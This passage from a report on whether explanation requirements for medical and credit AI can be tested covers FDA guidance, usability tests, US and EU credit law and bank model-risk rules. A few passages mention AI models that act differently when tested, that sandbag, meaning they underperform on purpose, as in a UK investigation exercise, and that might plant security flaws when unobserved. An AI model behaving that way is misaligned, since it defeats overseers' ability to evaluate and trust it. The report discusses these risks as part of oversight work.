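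Explanations help even less with harm that appears late. The mammography trial began in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, and any effect on deaths will take longer to measure. A doctor who knew which spot on an image raised a woman's score still wouldn't know whether the cancer there would ever have harmed her. Some late harms don't come from the model's errors. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed between the two periods, but if the doctors did lose skill, even a perfect explanation of the software would not have revealed it. A hospital could detect such a loss by regularly testing its doctors without the software.

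The most basic problem with outcome testing is that some systems may behave differently when tested. Shen assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input. Even if this is true of a language model, it may not help, because test inputs rarely look exactly like those in real use. A model that detects the difference can do well in the test and badly afterwards while still giving the same output for the same input. More test cases of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

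Evidence from inside the model would be valuable here, which may be the best argument for an interpretability requirement, but the experiments so far don't support relying on it. In the UK sandbagging game, investigators misjudged most of the models even though they could examine the activations. Further training exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but this method works by changing the model and observing its behaviour. A simpler model would avoid the problem, but nobody has one that can do what a language model does.

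## What explanations do medical regulators demand?

Companies that sell medical software must satisfy regulators as well as any acceptance criteria a hospital sets. In the United States, the main regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices, including some software, before they go on sale. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on software that advises clinicians, covers explanations in the most detail. The other relevant documents are transparency principles that the FDA shares with the British and Canadian regulators, a US draft on devices that use AI, and older US guidance on usability testing. All four documents are non-binding, but the first interprets a binding law.

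| Document | Hazard | Who must understand what | How a developer shows it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support guidance | Clinicians rely on the software instead of their own judgement | Health professionals: the basis of each recommendation | Information in the software or labelling, sometimes usability tests | None |
| Transparency principles | Unsafe use, undetected errors, bias | Anyone involved in a patient's care: whatever is relevant to them | Not specified | None |
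| Draft on AI devices | Users misread or misapply the output | Intended users: important information about the device and its output | Labelling, plus a usability evaluation if the information is there to control a risk | None for understanding |
| Usability guidance | Mistakes in use that could cause serious harm | Each group of users: how to do the critical tasks | Tests with at least 15 people per group | Success defined for each task, but no overall figure |

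### How an explanation can exempt software from regulation

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main US statute on drugs and devices. Under this section, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
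3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

A developer whose software meets all four can sell it without FDA review. The government can still bring a product back under regulation with a formal order if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

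The fourth condition concerns explanations. Software that fails it can still be sold, but as a device, which the FDA reviews for safety and effectiveness. Software that meets all four conditions gets no such review. A good explanation therefore removes an outside check on the model, and so does a bad one that the developer sincerely believes is good.

Explanations affect whether software counts as a medical device only for some products. Software that analyzes chest X-rays fails the first condition for exclusion, so it is a device no matter how well its output is explained, but software that analyzes the radiologist's written report might not be.

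The condition also concerns the software's purpose. As worded, it requires the developer to intend that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation and won't rely mainly on the recommendation itself. The law does not mention how often professionals succeed in doing so.

### What the FDA wants clinicians to see

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends four kinds of information:

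- **Purpose.** The intended use, users and patients.
- **Inputs.** Which medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it must be.
- **Development and testing.** A plain-language account of the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether these apply to their own patients.
- **This patient.** Relevant facts about the individual case, including what is missing or unexpected in the record.

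This applies even if the software is complex or proprietary. The FDA also wants developers to put the most useful facts first and avoid overloading the reader. Developers may use another approach if it still lets professionals review the basis.

The FDA gives examples of software that fails only because of its explanation. One suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the written report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, the use is not urgent, and the labelling describes its purpose. But clinicians can't tell exactly which information it uses, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. A second product, which ranks depression treatments using published studies, fails because it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies closest to the patient's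 case. A similar product that ranks cancer drugs and supplies this information meets the condition.

These examples are much more specific than "the software shall be explainable", and a reviewer could turn them into a checklist. But the checklist would show only whether the information is there, not whether anyone can use it. The FDA mentions testing only to say that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to find out whether they meet the condition. It does not specify which cases, what tasks, how many clinicians or what result would be good enough.

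A model similar to the pneumonia model, but used for non-urgent decisions, might suggest how soon to see patients again after they recover. If it had learned the asthma pattern, it would put people with asthma last. The developer would probably follow all four recommendations by describing the hospital records used, reporting high accuracy and telling the doctor that asthma lowered a patient's priority. A doctor who read the explanation carefully might object, but the developer could follow the recommendations without finding out how many doctors would.

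### No time to check

The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. An alert for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. Software that predicts the risk of future heart trouble may avoid FDA enforcement, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Software that recommends care for chronic back pain may also avoid enforcement, but not if the pain follows an accident.

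The reason is automation bias. The FDA distinguishes two errors of this kind, following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt, and says the bias increases when people have to act urgently. The agency also considers how automated the software is, but gives no scale.

The original pneumonia model would probably count as a device on these grounds, since physicians would use its score to decide the same day whether to admit a patient. Even software that uses daily measurements to predict hospital admission for heart failure counts as time-critical to the FDA.

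This rule is sensible because an explanation can't protect a patient if clinicians don't have time to read it. A developer could measure this by recording how long clinicians need to check a recommendation and comparing that with the time they have on a normal shift. But the FDA leaves "time-critical" undefined, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists this as an open question left over from the 2022 version.

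### What changed from 2022

The FDA published the new version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. In the 2022 version, the limit on urgent use came under the third condition, which is about recommendations. It now comes mainly under the fourth. Covington, a law firm, thinks the overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed. National Law Review noticed that at least one passage in the new version still tied urgency to the third condition. The correction removed one such reference, but several examples still cite both conditions.

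A bigger change is that the FDA now more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation, as Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, the software might recommend one antibiotic where a developer might previously have offered a list.

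In the radiology trial described earlier, lists made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though making the clinician choose may seem safer. So the change may do little harm if the single recommendation comes with reasons that a clinician can check.

### Too strict or too loose?

Software makers disliked the 2022 version. Covington mentions earlier concerns that the FDA had read the third condition too narrowly. In Medtech Insight's *Expert*, the lawyer Kyle Faget said makers might be "upset" at having to re-evaluate their products.

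For neural networks, the objection is not only that paperwork is costly, but that it may be impossible to show a physician the basis of a recommendation. The FDA accepts much of this in its draft on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft contrasts simple decision trees, which users can generally follow, with deep networks, which developers may be unable to explain completely even if they disclose every weight.

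The opposite worry is that looser rules will leave clinicians relying on software they can't check. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), another law firm's commentary, says the January changes let more products reach the market without FDA review. The FDA draft supports this worry too. It warns that users of AI devices may not be able to verify recommendations easily and independently, especially if they have little training in reading model outputs, the decision is urgent, or the model has no evident biological basis or keeps changing.

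If so, software built on a deep network should rarely meet the fourth condition. But the decision-support guidance mentions AI only as one approach that a developer may summarise, alongside expert panels and meta-analysis. The FDA doesn't explain how to reconcile these views.

Being able to review the basis may not be enough. Physicians in the dermatology trial could read the cited sources, but the citations may have misled some of them.

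Testing whether clinicians reliably reject the software's wrong recommendations would help to settle both complaints. If they do, it is hard to see why the developer should also have to explain every weight in a network. A longer label would not make up for clinicians failing the test.

### The 2024 transparency principles

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) on 13 June 2024. The same principles appear in the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, and Health Canada is the third partner. (Devices sold in Europe may also fall under the EU AI Act.)

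The regulators define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to relevant audiences. They define a device's "logic" as information about how it reached an output, and explainability as the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand. Explainability in this sense is close to interpretability as used in this report.

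The principles are hard to fail. The regulators say that sharing a device's logic is valuable when that logic is "available and easily understood". A supplier of an opaque model could therefore share no logic and still follow the principles, although clinicians may need help most with such a model. The audience also includes clinicians, patients, caregivers, administrators and the organisations that pay for care, who would each need a different test. The regulators describe the principles as considerations for good practice and set no threshold.

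They are more useful as a set of questions for someone writing a requirement: who needs the information, why they need it, what it is, and where, when and how it appears. Some of the suggestions are practical, such as having a device show a targeted warning when a case has certain features. Warnings of this kind helped in the apartment-price experiments.

### Devices that use AI

The FDA issued draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025 and had not finalised it by early October 2026. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

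The draft covers products that are already devices, so an explanation can't exempt them. The FDA recommends that the labelling describe the model's inputs, outputs, data, performance and known limitations, and explain any visualisations, such as heatmaps. It wants developers to test explanation tools, and warns that these could "significantly mislead users" unless developers design and validate them well for their intended users.

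The evaluation depends on what the developer says the information is for. If the developer relies on it to control a risk, the evaluation should show that users can find the information and apply it. For a complex device, this could mean a clinical study that records how users interpreted the output and what they did next. The developer should write the protocol in advance and justify the method. Like AMLAS, the draft ties the demand to a safety purpose. The FDA adds that telling people about a serious clinical risk may not be enough to control it, so a label stating that the pneumonia model underestimates risk in asthma patients might not make the model acceptable.

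The FDA's draft is much stricter about performance than about explanations, for which it asks only for "appropriate testing". For diagnostic accuracy, developers should set acceptance criteria before the study, test enough patients and compare a 95% confidence interval with the target. Showing only that the average meets the target is generally not acceptable. If the same patient appears several times, the analysis has to account for it. The same methods would work for explanations, except that the analysis would account for clinicians who each read several cases rather than patients who appear several times.

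It also mentions research showing that transparency information can more than double people's willingness to use a device, which is a doubtful benefit if the device is wrong.

### Usability tests as a model

Device makers already run human factors validation tests, which could include an explanation requirement. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), released in August, revises guidance from 2016. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision does not fundamentally change what the agency expects from validation testing.

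The tests concentrate on critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. In the 2016 text, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Participants should represent the real users, and the maker's own employees should almost never take part. The maker defines success for each task beforehand. Observers then record mistakes, such as priming an intravenous line while it is still connected to the simulated patient, and "close calls", in which someone makes a dangerous mistake but corrects it in time.

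Observers can't see whether someone has understood a warning, so the FDA also describes "knowledge tasks", which use open, neutrally worded questions. Interviews at the end help find the cause of each problem.

An explanation would fit quite easily into this kind of test. One scenario could present a patient with asthma and severe pneumonia to whom the model gives a low risk score. The physician would succeed by overruling the score and admitting the patient. If the physician first accepted the score, then changed the decision after reading the explanation, that would be a close call. Testers could also ask a knowledge question, such as "Why did the model give this patient a low score?", but a correct answer shouldn't count as success by itself, since a physician could name asthma and still see nothing wrong.

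Two of the FDA's rules would prevent easy ways of passing. First, participants should get about the same training as real users, with a gap before the test. The maker therefore couldn't warn them that the model might be faulty, as in the animal-photo experiments, unless real users get the same warning. Second, if participants make mistakes on a critical task, the maker has to provide data showing that its fix works, rather than just promise better instructions or more training.

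However, 15 people are too few for a strict pass mark. If one physician in ten would send the asthma patient home, all 15 would still get the case right about one time in five. Even if all 15 get it right, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

Giving each physician more cases adds less information than the number of readings suggests, because one physician's answers tend to be similar. Suppose each of the 15 physicians reads five wrong outputs, and the correlation between one physician's answers is 0.2. The 75 readings then give about as much information as 42 independent ones. To show that physicians accept no more than 20% of wrong outputs, the maker could allow only about three acceptances in 42, and physicians whose true acceptance rate is 10% would pass roughly 38% of the time. The maker would need 36 physicians, each reading five wrong outputs, to match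 the 100 independent readings in the earlier example, where the chance of passing was about 88%.

The FDA has good reason not to use a percentage, because it wants makers to analyse results qualitatively and find the cause of every mistake. Serious errors that persist are unacceptable unless the maker shows that it can't practically reduce them further and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. With a 20% limit alone, three of the 15 physicians could send the asthma patient home without anyone having to investigate why. An explanation requirement could combine a limit on the error rate with an investigation of each dangerous error.

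The weak point is which products get tested for usability. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*, Lenz (2026), a regulatory consultant, notes that it has not always been clear which devices need this testing in their submissions. FDA guidance issued in May (2026) sets out a risk-based framework for deciding what usability information to submit. But software that meets the four decision-support conditions isn't a device, so its maker submits nothing, and the FDA never sees evidence that clinicians can review the software's recommendations, even though the exemption depends on their being able to do so.

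### Generative AI

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way yet. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA paper sorts products by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It also proposes testing them somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with standard exams followed by checks such as simulated patients, clinicians' review or trials in real care.

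This approach is closer to judging a system by its results than to judging its explanations. It still needs acceptance criteria, which would come from design requirements, and Lenz complains that the FDA doesn't discuss how developers should define those requirements. Lenz argues that this question should come before any discussion of how to assess the products.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including having clinicians review sampled outputs. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to make this trade. If it does so now, it will rely on those clinicians to notice wrong answers. It could measure how well they do this with the same planted errors that a usability test would use.

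## What explanations do financial regulators and credit law demand?

When a lender refuses a loan, the law often requires an explanation for the applicant, whereas medical explanations mostly go to a professional deciding about a patient. The applicant may want to correct a mistake, improve a future application or find out whether the lender discriminated. Financial regulators also expect banks to understand their models well enough to manage the risk of using them. The two duties need different tests, because an applicant needs a brief explanation of one decision, while a bank's risk staff need to know how the model treats every kind of borrower.

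### Principal reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders to tell refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that an applicant scored too low or didn't meet its internal standards. Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The interpretations also state that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

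The notice need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can be accurate even if the model makes no sense. For example, if a model uses the age of the applicant's car, the lender has to disclose this even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

Regulation B's interpretations suggest two ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 200 points:

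| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 58 | 82 |
| Credit in use | 30 | 55 | 58 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 55 | 58 |
| Recent applications | 30 | 34 | 36 |
| Total | 150 | 202 | 234 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name credit in use and length of credit history under the first method, but payment history and credit in use under the second. Both notices would probably comply. An applicant who treated the first notice as advice might still fall short, because raising both factors to the average of applicants who narrowly passed would bring the score only to 190.

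*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes the same effect in a more complex model built from many small decision trees. When the comparison group consisted of passing applicants with more similar late-payment records, revolving credit became the leading factor.

Such models have no table of points, so lenders need an attribution method to divide the difference in score, and those methods often disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure proposed by a US bank. It fixes the number of reasons and ranks the possible notices of that length by their average contribution according to B-Shap, a relative of SHAP. They argue that any such procedure involves choosing which comparisons to make, which model responses count in an explanation's favour, and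 how to combine the results. The form and purpose of a refusal notice justify some of the bank's choices but leave others open.

They also prove that common measures of faithfulness, their word for fidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy and anyone with very high debts, and one applicant has both. "Recent bankruptcy" is a perfect explanation if the test is whether bankruptcy alone leads to refusal, but worthless if the test is whether removing the bankruptcy changes the result, since the debts would still lead to refusal. Regulation B helps here because the lender has to name both if both are principal reasons, but it doesn't specify which measure of fidelity to use or what score is high enough.

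A contract or an examiner could avoid part of the problem by making the lender declare its method in advance (the pass marks in this section's sample requirements are invented):

> For at least 99% of refused applicants, an auditor who reruns the lender's declared method shall get the same reasons the lender sent.

This would catch a lender that picks convenient reasons from a standard list. It would not catch a badly chosen method.

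### The consumer bureau's withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, used to say explicitly how the rule applies to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this applied even if the lender could not identify the reasons accurately. A footnote added that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to validate the accuracy of those explanations, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. This is close to a fidelity requirement, but it sets no numerical threshold.

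The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) says that lenders, who often use the sample form as a checklist, can't just tick the nearest reason if it doesn't reflect the real one. For example, if an algorithm denied someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) says that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the bureau won't rely on the documents while it reviews them and will reduce its own enforcement to what statute requires.

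Lenders must still give reasons even though the bureau withdrew its circulars. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or its official interpretations, and that the bureau did not criticise the reasoning of any particular circular. Courts can still find that reasoning persuasive. A lender that can't identify its principal reasons for a decision therefore still takes a legal risk, though the bureau is less likely to pursue it.

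The bureau has since eliminated or narrowed three other protections in Regulation B. Two organisations sued over these changes in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

An accurate reason for denying credit can also hide discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November warning from the Federal Reserve that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. "Rental history" might be the true principal reason for a refusal, but it wouldn't tell the applicant whom the factor excludes.

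### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. National courts have often read this right narrowly. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes rulings in Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the weights a model gives its factors across all cases. People can't learn from those weights what decided their own case.

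The EU Court of Justice went further on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, holding that a customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data in an automated credit check. A mobile phone company had refused the customer a €10-a-month contract because the check, run by Dun & Bradstreet, rated their credit as too poor.

The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't qualify. It may be enough to tell people to what extent different data about them would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

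Part of this duty is easy to test. If a company says that €2,000 less debt would have changed the outcome, an authority can rerun the model and check. Whether an explanation is intelligible is harder to settle, and like the FDA, the Court set no pass mark. One could be:

> After reading the explanation, at least 80% of refused applicants shall correctly identify which of four possible changes to their data would have led to approval.

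Eighty-seven correct answers from 100 independent readers would show this with 95% confidence.

Górski would probably object that such a test is too technical. He argues that lay people need a justification, meaning the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them. Judges aren't expected to report which of their neurons fired, and by the same reasoning a bank shouldn't send applicants a list of model weights. He is right that weights are useless to most applicants, but a bank could write a sensible justification for a refusal that the model made for some other reason. Regulation B and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling both guard against this by requiring an explanation of the factors or principles that the company actually used. A duty limited to justification would remove that check.

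### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing it must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. Both articles concern the lender's staff, while Article 86 gives the affected applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

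The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 13, 14 and 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed that Articles 13 and 14 would apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The Commission's proposal did not cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Commission also wanted to postpone the rules that classify them, so it is unclear how much anyone can do with the right to an explanation before December 2027.

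Article 86 of the AI Act may not apply to consumer loans. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive does. Article 18(8) of the directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, entitles consumers to a "clear and comprehensible" explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing. They can also ask for a review. These rights cover more cases than the GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing, although the Court of Justice has read that rule broadly, holding in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

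Górski considers it unclear what the directive's right covers. A lender might think it had explained the "logic" by saying that it used AI, listing the data or printing the formula. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which concerns similar wording in the GDPR, suggests that printing the formula would not be enough, at least if the formula is complex.

### Can an explanation show that a refusal was wrong?

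Refused applicants need to know what to change if they accept the decision, or need evidence against it if they think it was a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no single counterfactual can be relied on for both purposes. Suppose a woman would have got a loan if she had paid off a credit card, and also if she had been a man. The first counterfactual is useful advice, but only the second reveals a possible breach of the law, and a lender would surely prefer to send the first.

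*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves a more general limit on what an applicant can show by comparing an explanation with common sense. A counterfactual might reveal that a nearly identical person would have got the loan. If people that similar ought to get the same decision, the model has made a mistake with one of them, but the mistake could be approving the other person rather than rejecting the applicant.

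LIME has a similar weakness. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. That seems absurd, but even if it is, it shows only that the model's estimates are wrong for someone like the applicant. The third method, Anchors, finds a few facts that almost guarantee the same decision for similar people. It too can show only that the model makes an error for someone similar. Most models make such errors, so a lender has little reason to reverse the refusal.

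Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision, including proof that the data were wrong. If an applicant proves that the lender recorded the wrong income, and the model would approve the applicant with the right one, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. Another kind is relevant information that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. They show that decisions based on more evidence are on average at least as accurate as those based on less, if the decision-maker uses the evidence perfectly.

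The third is disagreement among equally good models. A lender could train many models in the same way, changing only choices such as the random starting point, and see how they treat one applicant. The chance that a model produced in this way decides the case wrongly is at least

min(share that approve, share that refuse).

If 30 of 100 models approve and 70 refuse, at least 30% are wrong, whichever decision is correct. This is good evidence that the case is uncertain, but weaker evidence that the refusal was wrong, because the 30 models that approve may be the mistaken ones. The method also can't detect an error that all the models share, and they would probably share one if they learned the asthma pattern from the same records.

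They argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to such evidence, including limited access to the model to try other inputs. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling doesn't go nearly that far. Lenders could reasonably object to the cost of training 100 models, and unlimited access would reveal a lot about a proprietary model.

The right to correct data is more practical, and Colorado is about to introduce it. The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), but Colorado re-enacted its AI law in May. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct it, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). PYMNTS reports that the state has now adopted rules that also cover loan servicing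 and debt collection (*Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

### What US bank supervisors expect

None of these rights helps with a fault that makes a bank approve too many loans. Suppose a bank gives customers who have lost their jobs extra time to pay, and they default less often as a result. A model trained on the bank's records could learn that losing a job makes a borrower safer, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The bank would then lend to people who can't repay. Since it refused none of them, it would send no notice that might expose the fault, and someone inside the bank would have to find it.

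The main US guidance on model risk management was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, until three federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

SR 26-2 mentions interpretability once. Checking whether a model is conceptually sound may involve examining the theory behind it, but for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank can therefore choose benchmarking and not measure interpretability. The guidance doesn't name any interpretability measures or say what result would be worrying.

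The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not complying. A footnote preserves their power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". An examiner might conclude that the bank with the job-loss fault had engaged in such a practice, but the examiner would be judging the whole bank, probably after it had lost money.

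The guidance covers conventional AI models but not generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves what controls these need. State regulators partly filled this gap in September by setting out how their examiners may assess AI, including generative AI, as PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports.

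### Canada and the United Kingdom

Other countries ask for more understanding, though they don't measure it either. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, compares guidelines from five countries. In Canada's guideline, E-23, then still a 2023 draft, the regulator expected the people who validate a model to make sure that relevant stakeholders could understand it. The regulator published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

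The UK's May 2023 principles for banks describe explainability as how far someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is roughly what this report calls interpretability. Banks must grade their models by risk, counting poor explainability towards a model's complexity, and check riskier models more often and more intensively. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, since the guidelines make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

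Models from outside suppliers are a particular problem. In a 2024 UK survey, half of the financial firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI they used. US and Japanese guidelines have let banks adapt their checks when a supplier won't disclose how its model works. The United Arab Emirates is stricter and says a bank must treat such a model as unfit for purpose if it doesn't fully understand it. But there is no test for whether a bank "fully understands" a model, so it is unclear when a bank has broken the rule. A bank that took the rule literally could hardly buy a neural network.

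### The case for accepting less explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think regulators should revise guidelines like these. They treat explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent". How much explainability is enough depends on the use and on who is assessing the model. A customer may be satisfied to hear that a mortgage would have been approved with 15% less debt, but a supervisor needs to know how the model behaves in general. They suggest that firms set a standard for each use, with stricter ones where a decision affects customers or an error could be expensive.

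Strict standards could also keep banks from using better models. Deep networks may predict defaults more accurately than simple models, which could help banks manage risk. At least one bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, has already used machine learning to calculate the capital it must hold. Developers would first have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones, including on very different inputs. If it performed "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could waive part of the explainability standard, but only if the model fell just short of that standard and the risk of its use allowed a waiver.

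The bank would have to add safeguards in return. These could include frequent tests of whether the outputs stay stable, closer monitoring, more human oversight and circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. For important uses, the bank should be ready to abandon the model quickly.

For capital calculations, they suggest allowing complex models only for some kinds of loan, or applying a stricter output floor. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standard formula and €60 billion under its own model. The international Basel III rules set a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, it must hold €5.8 billion instead of €4.8 billion. A floor of 85% for models that are hard to explain would raise this to €6.8 billion.

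An output floor is a good safeguard because it works even if nobody understands the model. But it only limits how much the bank can gain by underestimating its total risk. The model could still rank borrowers badly, and the floor does nothing for a customer the model wrongly refuses. Stability tests have a similar gap, because the model that treats job loss as a good sign would do so every time and still pass.

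Rudin would question whether banks face this trade-off often, because simple models tend to do well on data as noisy as loan repayments. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that a report co-written by the Canadian regulator takes a similar view. Requiring each bank to compare its model with simpler ones would show whether the trade-off exists in its own data.

The harder problem is that a supervisor can measure how much better a model performs, but not how far it falls short on explanation. The paper itself lists the lack of accepted measures among the limits of current methods. A planted-fault test could supply one. If reviewers find 95% of planted faults in the best simple model and 85% in the complex one, the gap is 10 percentage points, and a waiver could have limits on both sides:

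> The bank may use the complex model only if it makes at least 10% fewer errors on new loans than the best simple model and if reviewers find at least 85% of the faults planted in it.

Deciding whether the first figure is worth the second would still take judgement, but the bank and its supervisor would know what they were gaining and giving up.

### Evidence or opinion

The duties differ in how much a firm's critics could prove:

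| Duty | Evidence that could show a failure | What remains a matter of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| US refusal notices | The lender named a factor the model didn't score, or left out one that its own method ranked first | Whether the method was suitable and the reason specific enough |
| GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | The company sent only a formula, or rerunning the model contradicts its explanation | Whether the explanation was intelligible |
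| Consumer Credit Directive | The lender gave no explanation or refused a review | Whether the explanation was clear |
| Colorado's AI law | The bank withheld data that the model used | Little, for this part of the law |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions are missing, or staff can't override the system | Whether the system is transparent enough |
| E-23 and the UK principles | The bank has no records or independent validation | Whether people understand the model well enough |
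| SR 26-2 | None, because departing from it is not a failure | Whether the bank's practices were unsafe |

The duties to applicants are easier to fail because they require the lender to make a statement about one case, which someone can check against the model. They aren't necessarily more important for safety, since a lender could send accurate notices for years while using the job-loss model.

An experienced examiner may be good at judging when a bank's staff don't understand their own model. But the bank can't know in advance what will satisfy the examiner, and two examiners may disagree. "Clear", "intelligible" and "able to interpret correctly" all describe a reader's understanding, so regulators could move these terms into the middle column by testing readers.

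A bank doesn't have to wait for that. SR 26-2 already assumes that banks set their own thresholds for how far a model's predictions may drift from real outcomes. A bank could also set a threshold for its reviewers, such as finding nine out of ten planted faults before it uses a new lending model. No supervisor would penalise the bank for missing that target, so it would have to be willing to hold back a profitable model if its reviewers fell short.

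## Have AI developers set interpretability goals that can be failed?

A bank can check its lending model by watching which loans go bad. A large language model is harder to check, because it may have dangerous aims or habits that behavioural tests miss. For example, it might behave well when it recognises a test and otherwise put security flaws into its developer's software. Looking inside the model might expose this, and some people have tried to specify what such an inspection should achieve.

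### Testing the developer's understanding

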